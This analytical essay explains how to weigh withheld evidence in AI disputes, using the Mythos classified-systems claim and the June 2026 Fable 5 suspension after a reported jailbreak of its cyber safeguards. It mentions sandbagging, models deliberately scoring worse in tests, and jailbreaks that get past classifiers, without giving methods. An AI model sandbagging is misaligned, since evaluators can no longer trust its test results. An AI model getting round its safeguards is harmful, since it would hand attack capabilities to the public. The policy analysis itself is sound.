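# Unpublished evidence in disputes over AI incidents and capabilities: how to judge it and how to publish it credibly

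## What unpublished evidence is and why it is withheld

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI), and the governments that oversee them, often make public claims about AI models without publishing the supporting material. Withheld evidence is material that a party says supports a claim but has not made public. It may be a test result, a log of what a model did, a classified briefing or an unnamed source's account. Readers have to decide how much to believe, and officials have to decide what to do, without seeing the evidence.

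Developers hold most unpublished evidence. In the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the research written with guidance from over 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that developers know what data they trained a model on, what safety problems arose during development and how the model did on internal tests, but keep much of this undisclosed. Governments increasingly have evidence of their own. The US National Security Agency (NSA) has a key role in a voluntary government programme for testing models. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the agency's deputy director did not say which companies take part.

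### The claim about classified systems

On 11 June 2026 Senator Mark Warner, the vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, argued at a public hearing that advanced models should have to be tested before release. In support, he said that Mythos, a model by the US developer Anthropic, "broke into almost all of our classified systems" and needed only hours to do it. He attributed this to General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and the military's Cyber Command. The Senate Banking Committee's *AI and the American Dream* (2026) lists four witnesses for the hearing, none from the NSA or Anthropic.

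Twelve days later a US official, speaking on condition of anonymity, gave the Associated Press a narrower version. The official said Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had tested Mythos together under Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic lets vetted organisations use the model to secure critical software. Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but the official said this did not mean it could exploit them in that time.

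Warner and the official made different claims. A vulnerability is a flaw that could let an intruder into a system, and exploiting it means using it to get in, which can take much more work. Warner described completed break-ins to nearly everything. The official said that some flaws were found and, in the agency's account, gave no figure for how many systems had them. An agency can patch flaws found in a friendly test, but a model that could enter almost any classified network within hours would be a much more urgent problem. Still, the official did not flatly deny Warner's version. The statement that finding flaws in hours does not show that Mythos could exploit them in hours leaves open the possibility that it did exploit them, then or later. Both accounts may describe the same test, with a detail lost between Rudd and Warner, or one of them may be wrong.

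The public could not find out which version was true. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment to the Associated Press, and the White House and the Defense Department did not immediately answer questions for Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos finds vulnerabilities in classified US govt systems* (2026). According to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours*, no government agency had publicly confirmed Warner's claim, and nobody had disclosed which systems it concerned. To choose between the two versions, a reader would want to know which systems the testers had Mythos attack, what access and tools it had at the start, how much people helped it, and what the testers counted as breaking in. The reason for keeping some of this secret is clear, since a list of vulnerabilities in classified networks would be useful to any hostile intelligence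 service.

Meanwhile, the stronger version of the claim spread. The Economist's *Australia locked out of Anthropic’s most advanced AI models* quoted Warner without a caveat, and social media users reported his words as the NSA confirming a breach. According to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*, Shashank Joshi, who had quoted Warner in The Economist, then wrote that it "would be a mistake to read that literally". He thought the result "surely" depended on other tools and very particular conditions. That is a sensible guess, but Joshi did not claim to have seen the test either.

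### Four kinds of claim

A capability claim states what a model can or cannot do, for example that it can find flaws in software. It would normally rest on a repeatable test, with a record of the tasks, the model version, the tools it had, the number of attempts and the share that succeeded. Showing that a model cannot do something is much harder than showing that it can, because one genuine success is enough to show the ability, while a hundred failures may only mean that the testers went about it badly. Models can also do worse in tests than they do elsewhere, which researchers call sandbagging. Bengio and colleagues note that researchers have observed this in experiments.

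A safety claim is a claim that a model, with its safeguards, is safe enough to release or to use in some way. Part of the evidence comes from red-teaming, in which people or automated systems act as adversaries and look for weaknesses, including jailbreaks (prompts that get past the model's safeguards). Some developers also refer to safety cases, which Bengio and colleagues define as step-by-step arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to run in a given setting. The setting matters because a model that is safe enough for a few vetted customers may not be safe enough for everyone. Bengio and colleagues also report that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurances that a model will avoid specific harmful behaviours, so publishing the evidence would not remove all doubt.

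An incident claim is a claim that a model or its users did a particular thing at a particular time. Readers would expect it to be supported by logs, account records, timestamps and traces on the affected machines, preferably from more than one party so that they can compare them.

Accusing someone of responsibility for an incident requires proof that it happened, evidence that ties the accused to it, such as accounts, payments or network addresses, and grounds for ruling out other people who could have left the same traces. A party can have excellent evidence that an incident happened but very little evidence of who did it.

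People move from one kind of claim to another. Warner's sentence was worded as an incident claim, that the tool broke in. He used it to argue about what advanced models can do, and people online took it for news of an attack. A log of the test would show whether Mythos got in, but it might not show whether Mythos could break into a network that nobody had prepared for a test.

### System cards, elicitation and baselines

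The main public document for claims about a model's capabilities and safety is usually the system card, a report on tests, risks and safeguards that the developer publishes with the model. The developer chooses what goes in, so even a long card is usually selective disclosure, which means publishing some of the evidence one holds and withholding the rest, for good or bad reasons.

How informative a test result is depends heavily on elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out the model's best performance. The same model may look weak or strong depending on how testers word the instructions, what tools they give it, how long they let it work and how many times they let it try. So a developer who reports that a model failed at a dangerous task should also report how hard its testers tried to make it succeed. Conversely, a skilled team with unusual access may have produced an alarming result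 that an ordinary user never would.

A result also needs a baseline comparison, which means running the same test on older or weaker models, or with no model, to see what the new one adds. If a new model finds forty flaws in a program and last year's model finds thirty-eight of them, the new one adds little. Bengio and colleagues describe how some companies frame the risk they will accept as marginal risk, the extent to which a new model increases risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose.

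Part of the Mythos dispute was about how the model compared with a baseline. The Next Web (2026) held that the model's underlying ability was not in dispute, whether or not the more colourful account was true. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives signed a letter against the government's June restrictions on Anthropic's newest models. They agreed that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and weaponising flaws, but wrote that they were "not uniquely good at these tasks". Warner's sentence gives no baseline, so a reader cannot tell how an older model, or a good human team with the same access, would have done on the same systems.

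### Why parties keep evidence back

Holders of evidence have several reasons for not publishing it, and more than one usually applies at once.

- The material could help someone do harm. A complete record of how a model produced a dangerous output may also serve as instructions for producing it again.
- It describes a flaw that nobody has fixed yet. This reason ought to weaken with time, because publication becomes much less dangerous once the owners of the affected systems have installed a fix.
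- It would expose an intelligence source. Even a harmless fact can give a source away if only a few people were in a position to know it.
- It contains trade secrets, such as training methods or the design of an internal test. Publishing the test questions can also spoil the test, since later models may train on the answers.
- It contains private information. Logs of a model's use may include what customers typed, and the victim of an intrusion may not want its name or its weaknesses made known.
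- The holder is in litigation or expects to be. Its lawyers will want it to say little, because an opponent can use each statement against it, and a court may have ordered secrecy.
- It is embarrassing. The evidence may be thinner than the claim, or it may show that the holder was careless or slow.

Hardly anyone publicly gives embarrassment as the reason for withholding evidence. A party with something to hide can easily cite security, privacy or legal advice, in much the same words as a party whose reasons are real. Outsiders would have to read a file to check whether it would expose a source, and the holder does not let them. Bengio and colleagues describe this problem with training data, where companies have legitimate reasons to say little, including intellectual property, competitive advantage and model security, but nondisclosure can also conceal problematic practices, such as training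 on copyrighted or unlicensed work.

Mixed motives make it even harder to judge why evidence is withheld. An incident log might contain a customer's private messages, details of an unpatched flaw and proof that staff ignored a warning for a week. The company could truthfully cite the messages and the flaw as reasons to withhold the log, and also be glad that the ignored warning stays hidden. Even if an outsider could establish that the stated reasons were genuine, they still wouldn't know whether the company had others.

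Outsiders cannot easily produce their own evidence either. Bengio and colleagues report that building a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which prevents most researchers from replicating one independently, and that the leading companies have internal systems more capable than those available to the public. Access can be restricted even when a model is finished and in use. For example, someone outside Project Glasswing who doubted Warner's claim could not just test it by running Mythos on a comparable network.

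### Levels of access

A holder has options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. The table lists them roughly from most to least open. An outside reviewer is a person or body, not employed by the party making the claim, who sees the unpublished evidence and reports on it.

| Level | What the holder provides | What the public can check |
|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Data and methods and, where the claim needs it, the model itself | Nearly everything, including by repeating the test |
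| Redacted text | The document with some passages removed | Whether the visible parts support the claim; not what the gaps contain |
| Named outside reviewer | The evidence to the reviewer, and the reviewer's findings to everyone | The reviewer's competence, independence and terms of access |
| Unnamed reviewer or source | An account from someone whose identity the public does not know | The record of the outlet or body that vouches for the person |
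| Bare assertion | The claim alone | The speaker's record, and whether the claim fits known facts |

The order is only rough. A competent reviewer who has read the whole file may describe it more accurately than a published version with half its pages missing, particularly if the holder chose which pages to remove. Holders can also combine levels through tiered access, where the amount of evidence each reader sees depends on what they need and how far the holder has vetted them.

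Both statements about Mythos rank near the bottom of the table, and neither came with a document. Warner's assertion had two names behind it, his own and Rudd's, so both men have something to lose if it proves false. The official's statement reached the public through a news agency with a reputation to protect, but readers could not judge whether the official had been close to the test or had an interest in playing it down.

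### GPT-2 and staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, but released only a small version. It withheld the full model because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology", as quoted in ADTmag's *OpenAI Releases Update of GPT-2 Unsupervised Language Model* (2019). A later paper, reported by VentureBeat, said the releases were staggered to allow time for risk analysis and so that findings from smaller versions could inform decisions about larger ones. In August, when a version with 774 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) was already out, OpenAI wrote that a partner's findings or malicious use could still change its plan to release the full version, which had about 1.5 billion. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which had staged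 the release of its own model, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, answered that the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that somebody had to create them.

OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November 2019 and reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Futurism suggested that OpenAI might have overstated the threat. OpenAI's accompanying report was more mixed. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had found that extremist groups could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda. But a survey by partners at Cornell University gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version. OpenAI cited the small increase from the 774-million-parameter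 version as a reason to release the full model. This baseline comparison is reasonable, but it measures how convincing readers found the text, not how much harm anyone could do with it.

The lack of observed misuse is weaker evidence, because the general public had only the smaller versions for those nine months and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not be aware of all threats. OpenAI may have been too alarmed in February, or the delay may have done some good; the record does not show which. But from November, other researchers could download the full model and test it themselves.

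## What to infer from what a party leaves out

A reader can often judge a claim roughly without seeing the evidence for it, using what the party said, the reason it gave for secrecy and what it chose to publish. Six questions help, and it is best to ask them in this order because the later ones are hard to answer without the first two.

1. What exactly is the party claiming? A claim has to be specific enough for someone to check. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a doctor who calls himself the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is hard to verify because it is unclear what "best" means. Senator Warner's claim that Mythos "broke into" classified systems is vague in the same way.
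2. What is the party holding back, and what reason does it give? The reason should fit the material. An unpatched flaw is a good reason to withhold the details of the flaw, but a much weaker one for withholding how many attempts the model needed to find it.
3. What would the party have published if the evidence were good? Picture the best evidence that could exist for the claim, take away whatever the stated reason really covers, and see what remains. If a party with good evidence would gladly have published the remainder and this party didn't, that counts against the claim.
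4. Who else has seen the evidence? It may be an affected company, another agency, a court or an outside reviewer. It matters whether they were free to disagree in public, and whether they saw the raw material or a summary that the party wrote.
5. What can outsiders test without it? They may be able to run a public model on a similar task, or look for things that ought to exist if the claim is true, such as security patches or a victim's own report.
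6. What would show the claim false? The party should answer this before more evidence comes out. Otherwise it can adjust a vague claim to fit whatever appears.

Working out what a party would have published is the hardest of these, because it means inferring something from what the party left out. Economists have studied this kind of inference since about 1980, mostly as it applies to sellers and company managers.

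### The unravelling argument

A party can hide verifiable evidence but cannot alter it without detection. In theory, hiding it does not improve readers' opinion of the party if everyone knows the party has the evidence, the party could publish it without expense or other burden, and the party wants readers to think as well of the party as possible.

Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* illustrates this with students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. Suppose at first only students with at least 3.8 show their grades. An employer will then estimate a silent student's average at 2.9, halfway between 2.0 and 3.8, so every silent student above 2.9 would do better to disclose. Once they do, the silent students all have between 2.0 and 2.9. The employer's estimate falls to 2.45, and the students above that start disclosing too. The next estimate is about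 2.2. This continues until only a student with exactly 2.0 has nothing to gain from disclosing, and the employer can safely infer the worst possible grade from silence.

The process cannot stop halfway. If it stopped at some cutoff, a student with exactly that grade would have to do equally well by showing the grade or hiding it. This would be true only if the average grade of the silent students equaled the cutoff, but they are all below it.

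Grossman extends the argument to vague statements. He imagines a seller whose box could hold from zero to 100 apples, and who can be vague about the number but cannot lie. If the seller says the box has at least six apples, the buyer should conclude that it has exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". Suppose a developer reports in a system card only that a model scored below the developer's own danger threshold on some test. By the same reasoning, the score was probably just below the threshold, because a developer with a much lower score would have wanted to publish it.

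Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a similar result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product. The buyer assumes that whatever the salesman withholds is unfavourable, an attitude Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism". Milgrom points out that the buyer must be able to detect concealment, as if he could verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". Outsiders can almost never verify such a statement from a developer or an intelligence agency.

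Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few data points. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that each of the others is no better than the worst one reported. Someone reading a press statement or a system card is in a similar position. Suppose a developer runs twenty independent tests, each equally likely to give any score from 0 to 1, and publishes the best three. On average those three scores will be about 0.95, 0.90 and 0.86, although the average across all twenty is 0.5. A reader who knows that there were twenty tests can allow for this, so it helps to ask how many tests the party ran, especially since that number is rarely dangerous to publish.

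### When publishing has a cost

Publishing evidence about AI models often does have a cost, such as a lost trade secret or a spoiled test. Robert Verrecchia added a cost of disclosure to the argument in 1983, and Smith sets out a simple version. The party publishes only if its result is good enough to be worth the cost. If c is the cost and T is the cutoff for publishing, a party whose result is exactly T gets T − c by publishing and the average of all the results below T by staying silent, and these two amounts are equal.

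If results are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and a party publishes only those above a threshold T, the hidden results average T/2. At the threshold, publishing and staying silent leave the party equally well off, so T − c = T/2, where c is the cost of publishing, and T = 2c. If the cost is 0.1, the party publishes results above 0.2 and hides the rest. If the cost is 0.5 or more, it publishes nothing, however good its evidence. When the cost is small, silence still points to a weak result, but readers should not assume the worst possible one, because at a cost of 0.1 the hidden results average 0.1 rather than 0.

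Smith mentions the common criticism that the cost of disclosure in this model doesn't depend on the result. This is a serious problem when applying the model to capability claims. A log of an AI model finding serious flaws is more useful to an attacker than a log of it failing, so the strongest evidence of a dangerous ability may also be the most harmful to publish. A developer or agency may therefore withhold a log because the result was weak or because publishing a strong result would help attackers.

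### Dye's model of a party that may have nothing to publish

The unravelling argument also fails when readers are unsure whether the party has anything it could publish. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would not affect their firms' future earnings. According to Smith, Dye's answer is that outsiders can't tell a manager with bad news from one with no news, and a manager with no news can't prove it. Smith adds that the same holds if some managers have information but can't credibly convey it. A party whose evidence really is classified is in much the same position as those managers.

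Suppose the party holds evidence and is free to publish it with probability p. Suppose also that results are equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and that the party hides every result below a cutoff t. If the party publishes nothing, either it has no evidence it is free to publish, or its result is below t.

- The party had nothing it could publish. This has probability 1 − p, and the true result then averages 1/2.
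- The party could have published but its result was below t. This has probability p × t, and the result then averages t/2.

The reader's best estimate is the average of 1/2 and t/2, weighted by those probabilities:

[(1 − p)/2 + pt²/2] / [(1 − p) + pt]

A party whose result is exactly t gains nothing by choosing one way or the other, so this estimate must equal t. Multiplying both sides by the denominator gives

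(1 − p)/2 + pt²/2 = (1 − p)t + pt²

and collecting the terms gives

pt² + 2(1 − p)t − (1 − p) = 0

This is a quadratic equation in t, and its positive solution is

t = (√(1 − p) − (1 − p)) / p

The total probability of silence, (1 − p) + pt, then equals √(1 − p). The share of silent parties that are hiding something is pt divided by this total, or 1 − √(1 − p).

| Probability that the party has evidence and is free to publish it (p) | It hides results below (t) | Chance that it is silent | Chance that a silent party is hiding a result |
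|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

The more plausible a party's excuse for secrecy, the more bad results it can hide. If readers think there is a 50% chance that the party really can't publish, it can safely hide everything in the bottom 41% of the scale, but if they think the chance is 1%, it can safely hide only the bottom 9%. This works even when the excuse is false, because readers can only go by how often such excuses are true.

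National security is a good excuse in this sense, since everyone knows that agencies often hold things they can't publish. A reader should therefore infer less from an agency's silence than from a company's when the company has no obvious reason for secrecy. But an agency can also hide an embarrassing result more easily, because most silent parties in its position are innocent, as in the first row of the table.

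Honest parties do badly when readers find their excuse for not publishing implausible. In the bottom row, readers estimate 0.09 for a party that really cannot publish, although its true result could be anything and averages 0.5. Such a party can gain a lot by proving that its excuse is genuine, for instance by letting someone readers trust confirm that a flaw is still unpatched. That person wouldn't need to comment on whether the party's claim is true.

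Grossman suggests that sellers who can't easily prove quality can instead offer a warranty against something the buyer will be able to observe later, such as a car breaking down. The buyer should then be suspicious of a seller who offers less than full cover. Similarly, a developer that can't publish its safety tests could agree in advance to withdraw the model if a particular kind of failure occurs. A developer that had seen bad results would be less willing to agree, so the agreement would be some evidence that the tests went well, though not proof.

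Dye's model also limits how suspicious a reader should be. The cutoff is always below the average result, so the party never has a reason to hide an above-average one. Smith cites a finding by Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer that the estimate in the model is the lowest that any disclosure policy could produce. A reader who responds to silence by estimating t has therefore already made the most pessimistic estimate that is consistent with p.

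In practice nobody can measure p, so the figures are more useful for showing the direction of an inference than for estimating its size in a real dispute. The calculation also assumes that a party's freedom to publish doesn't depend on how good its result is, which is often doubtful for AI models. Developers and agencies have the best reasons to keep a test secret when it reveals the most dangerous abilities, so silence after such a test is evidence of an alarming result even if the party is completely honest.

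Silence is also harder to interpret in practice because news may come out in other ways. Ilan Guttman, Ilan Kremer and a co-author at Tel Aviv University (2024) describe a model in which outside reports may be real or fake, and a manager must decide what to disclose without knowing what those reports will contain. In their model, managers still hide the worst results and publish the best, but they publish only some of the results in between, so there is no single cutoff for a reader to infer.

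The second is that people disclose bad news more often than these models predict. Smith reports that company managers often do, and suggests that they may want a reputation for being forthcoming or fear lawsuits if they withhold it. Developers have similar motives. A system card with several unflattering results is some evidence that the developer isn't just publishing its best ones. It is weaker evidence about any particular missing result, since a developer might well disclose five small problems and withhold a large one.

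### What counts as good news

So far we have assumed that the reader knows which results the party would like to show. With AI developers, this is often unclear. A developer may gain from making its models seem safe to regulators, or powerful to investors and customers. A test in which a model breaks into a well-defended network hurts the developer's case with regulators but helps it with investors and customers.

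Smith describes a model by Wagenhofer (1990) that fits this situation fairly well. A firm wants to impress investors, but the better its news is, the more likely another party is to take action that harms it. In some equilibria the firm discloses only moderate results. A developer might publish evidence that its new model is somewhat better at finding software flaws than the last one. It would keep quiet if the model were no better, which would disappoint investors, or if it were so much better that a government might restrict it. An outsider would have trouble telling from the silence alone whether the result was dull or alarming.

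Governments have mixed interests too. A government that has restricted a model, as the US government did with Anthropic's newest models in June 2026, looks better if the evidence of danger is strong. But an agency responsible for the networks used in a test may want their flaws to look minor. In the Mythos dispute, Warner was arguing for compulsory testing, and the more alarming version helped his argument. The anonymous official may have wanted to reassure people about classified networks. These motives don't show that either account was wrong, but a reader has to start from them to work out what each man would have left out.

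It helps to write down what the party gains from being believed before looking at what it published, and to compare what it tells different audiences. If a developer tells customers that a model is a great advance in security work and tells regulators that the model adds little to existing risk, the developer should be able to explain why both are true using the same test results.

### How people respond to silence and secrecy

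The unravelling argument assumes that readers treat silence with suspicion, and many people don't. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a simple game in which a sender chose whether to disclose private information to a receiver, who then acted on what the sender had or hadn't shown. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Receivers acted in line with their stated beliefs about what silence meant, but many were not sceptical enough.

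How much the senders withheld depended strongly on what they believed the receivers would do, and on average those beliefs were accurate. So senders with bad information weren't making a mistake when they stayed silent.

The receivers lacked scepticism when they did not get repeated feedback. This is discouraging for disputes about AI, where readers seldom get such feedback. Someone who gives a developer the benefit of the doubt over an unpublished test may never find out what the test showed, and so may never learn to be more careful. But unlike the laboratory game, these disputes also involve journalists, regulators and rival companies who can point out what is missing, and some of them are likely to be more suspicious than the average participant.

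Secrecy can also make evidence seem better than it is. *The Secrecy Heuristic* (Travers, Van Boven and Judd, 2013) reports three experiments on American foreign policy, which found that people treated secrecy as a sign of quality. In one, participants gave secret information more weight than public information when making recommendations about foreign political candidates. In another, participants read documents presented as the work of the State Department and the National Security Council, and rated them as better when the documents were supposedly secret.

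*Do You Wanna Know a Secret?*, in The New York Times, describes one of the researchers' tests. Participants read two real policy papers from 1995, both released through a freedom of information request, about whether the United States should intervene to stop a sale of fighter jets between foreign countries. The researchers reported that people tended to think national security decisions were wiser and better reasoned when they were based on information labelled secret, even though the information was the same.

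These results probably apply best to claims by US security agencies. A statement that a classified test found a model to be dangerous resembles the material in the experiments, and some readers will find it more credible because it is classified. It is less clear that a company would benefit in the same way. People may think that governments keep secrets because they are valuable and companies keep them because they are embarrassing, but the experiments did not test this.

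The participants in the test with the 1995 papers could read what they were judging, whereas someone who hears about withheld evidence can't. That might make the effect stronger, because no weak passage can spoil the impression, but it might also make people more suspicious. The experiments also measured how good people thought the information was, not whether they would believe a claim that another party publicly disputes.

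The participants had some reason for their judgment, because agencies do sometimes have secret information that is better than anything public. But a "secret" label shows only that somebody decided to restrict the material. One way to guard against the effect is to imagine the same words in a public report that leaves out the evidence, and ask how convincing they would be.

Unnamed officials may have a similar influence. *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024), which draws on two survey experiments with nationally representative samples, argues that unattributed comments by officials can raise public support for the use of force, because people infer from them that the policy is succeeding. Those experiments were about military action, but the narrower account of the Mythos test also came from an unnamed official, and it would be a mistake to assume that readers doubted it for that reason.

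### When opponents bring out the truth

If readers aren't suspicious enough on their own, an opponent of the party may disclose what it left out. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines whether competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information, assuming that the information is verifiable. It finds that a decision-maker who reasons strategically and is well informed about the issue and the parties' preferences may not need competition, because suspicion alone can force full disclosure. An unsophisticated or poorly informed decision-maker does need help, but competition is not generally enough.

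Competition helps such a decision-maker when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Gentzkow and Kamenica restate this condition as a requirement that, whatever the truth is, at least one party wants it known. Suppose a developer says its model had no part in an intrusion, an accuser says it did, and both have the complete logs. If the logs clear the model, the developer will publish them, and if they don't, the accuser will, so the public doesn't have to work out what anyone's silence means.

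This can fail in several ways. Often only one party has the evidence. A developer's critic may be strongly motivated to publish an internal test result but has usually never seen it. A rival developer knows a lot about AI models but doesn't have the other company's logs. The parties may also be bound by the same classification rules or confidentiality agreement, which can keep them from publishing however strongly they disagree. And if a party can easily forge evidence, the public may end up with two sets of documents and no way to tell which to believe.

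Opponents may also share an interest in leaving something out. A developer and an agency that dispute how dangerous a model is might both prefer not to reveal that their joint test was badly designed. Two rival developers might both be happy for the public to overestimate what leading models can do. A loud public argument can then lead people to think that everything relevant has been disclosed, when neither side has any reason to mention the most important point.

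An opponent's silence can be evidence, but only if the opponent had the material and was free to use it. Anthropic and the NSA both declined to comment on Warner's version. Both should have known whether it was right from the joint test described by the anonymous official. If either had been free to speak and had badly wanted to correct him, its silence would have supported his account. But the test concerned classified systems, and neither had an obvious interest in a public quarrel with a senior senator, so their silence is weak evidence either way.

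## Testing a government's claim: the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the day after Senator Warner's remarks about Mythos, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to its two newest models, and Anthropic switched them off for everyone. The government acted after hearing about a report by researchers at Amazon, which neither Amazon nor the government published during the dispute. But people on both sides had read the report and some described it in public, so outsiders had several ways to test the government's claim without seeing it.

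### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. The safeguards included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block the model's answer when a request appears to seek help with a cyberattack. Anyone who got past them might be able to use capabilities that Anthropic had decided to withhold from the public.

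US officials had some chance to test Fable 5 before the launch. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) lists them, the UK's AI Security Institute and private organisations among the testers who spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards. Anthropic wrote that none of them had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). But in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, a source close to the company said only that the government knew of the release and did not object. Neither outlet cited a document. Approval would undercut the government's later complaints much more than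 a failure to object would.

According to Axios, Amazon called administration officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June to share its report, and at least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. Those calls would strengthen the claim if each company had found the problem independently. But Axios does not name the companies or describe what they had seen, and they may only have heard about Amazon's finding.

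It is also unclear why Amazon was testing the model. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said that the government had asked Amazon for feedback. Amazon said that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it does not share the details. *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers* (The Next Web) points out that Amazon is Anthropic's largest investor and its cloud host. Amazon therefore stood to lose money from a shutdown, which makes it less likely that it exaggerated the finding, although it also has government customers and may have wanted to help them.

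The two sides give different accounts of Friday 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and provided no further details. Politico, as cited by Nolan, reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in several calls with officials that the jailbreak was narrow. If so, he knew roughly what worried them by the end of the day.

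The order came at 5:21 p.m. in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It applied to foreign nationals anywhere, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers that night.

In its statement that day, Anthropic wrote that the government had given it only "verbal evidence" of a potential jailbreak. It also wrote that it had reviewed a report it believed was the basis for the order, which it had evidently got from a source other than the government. Kahn (2026), in Fortune, writes that it remains unclear when Amazon first contacted Anthropic about the problem.

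### The Commerce Department's letters

At first, neither the report nor the order was public. Bloomberg published the order on 16 June, according to an essay in the Harvard Law Review. It was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs an export licence. Bloomberg reported in *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026) that Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Reuters, however, reported that he cited a fear that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models.

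Both descriptions can be right, because Lutnick named a risk without giving the facts behind it. That risk also closely matches the one in the regulation he used. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the rule lets the department require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk of "military-intelligence end use". Lutnick would have needed to cite that risk whether his evidence was strong or weak, so a reader can infer very little about the strength of the evidence from his citing it.

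On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick asking for the factual basis of the order, the technical evaluations behind it and the names of the bodies that had taken part (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They also asked whether other available models had the same capability and whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the problem first. They offered to hold a classified meeting if necessary. The need for secrecy might justify withholding a jailbreak from the public, but it is a much weaker reason for withholding the evaluations from members of Congress in a closed session.

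On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5. He wrote that talks with Anthropic had "yielded significant progress" and that his department had evaluated the "diversion risks", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The public still had no account of what the evaluation had found. The model with fewer safeguards came back before the one with more. That order makes sense if the department was mainly worried about who might use the models, because it could vet a short list of organisations but not the general public.

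Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports Lutnick's reasons. Anthropic had promised to look for and report security risks, work with the government on how it releases models, and disclose malicious use of Fable or Mythos. The department had also updated its evaluation of the risk. It reserved the right to reimpose the controls.

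As Baran describes them, these grounds neither include a finding that the original order was a mistake nor show that it was right. A government that had correctly identified a danger would lift the controls once the company had dealt with it, but one that had overreacted might also want some promises from the company before backing down, and would probably write a very similar letter.

### The administration's case

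David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, gave the fullest public defence of the order in a post on 13 June. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reproduces part of it. Sacks wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had come forward with a jailbreak of the safeguards separating Fable from Mythos's unrestricted cyber capabilities. By his account, the administration asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. Sacks said the administration then issued the order "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak.

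Sacks also argued that Anthropic was being inconsistent. He said the company had presented itself as putting safety first and had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon, but was now describing a jailbreak of a model built on Mythos as minor. He thought a jailbreak that let people operate a cyberweapon was serious almost by definition.

Other officials complained about how Anthropic had handled the release. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company had shown a "lack of seriousness" and had been "overly confident", and that the government would never have issued the order if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. Senior White House officials told Politico that the controls were a last resort after hours of asking the company to work with them. Another official told Axios that any model at or above Mythos's level would have to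 go through the administration, so that the government could first make sure its national security systems were hardened enough.

This is a better case than some of the critics allowed. Anthropic writes that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws more effectively than any other model. If only a safeguard keeps the public from using such a model, and a credible company reports a way around it, an official might reasonably want the model offline until someone establishes the extent of the problem. Taking the model offline is easy to reverse, unlike a successful attack on a hospital or a power grid.

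Anthropic does not really dispute that it declined to withdraw the model voluntarily. It wrote on 12 June that a narrow potential jailbreak should not be a reason to recall a model used by hundreds of millions of people. The claim that it refused to fix the problem is harder to assess. Anthropic announced a fix on 30 June, after about two weeks of work with the government, so it could hardly have had one ready on the afternoon of the order. Its choice that day was probably between withdrawing Fable 5 and leaving it online with the jailbreak still working.

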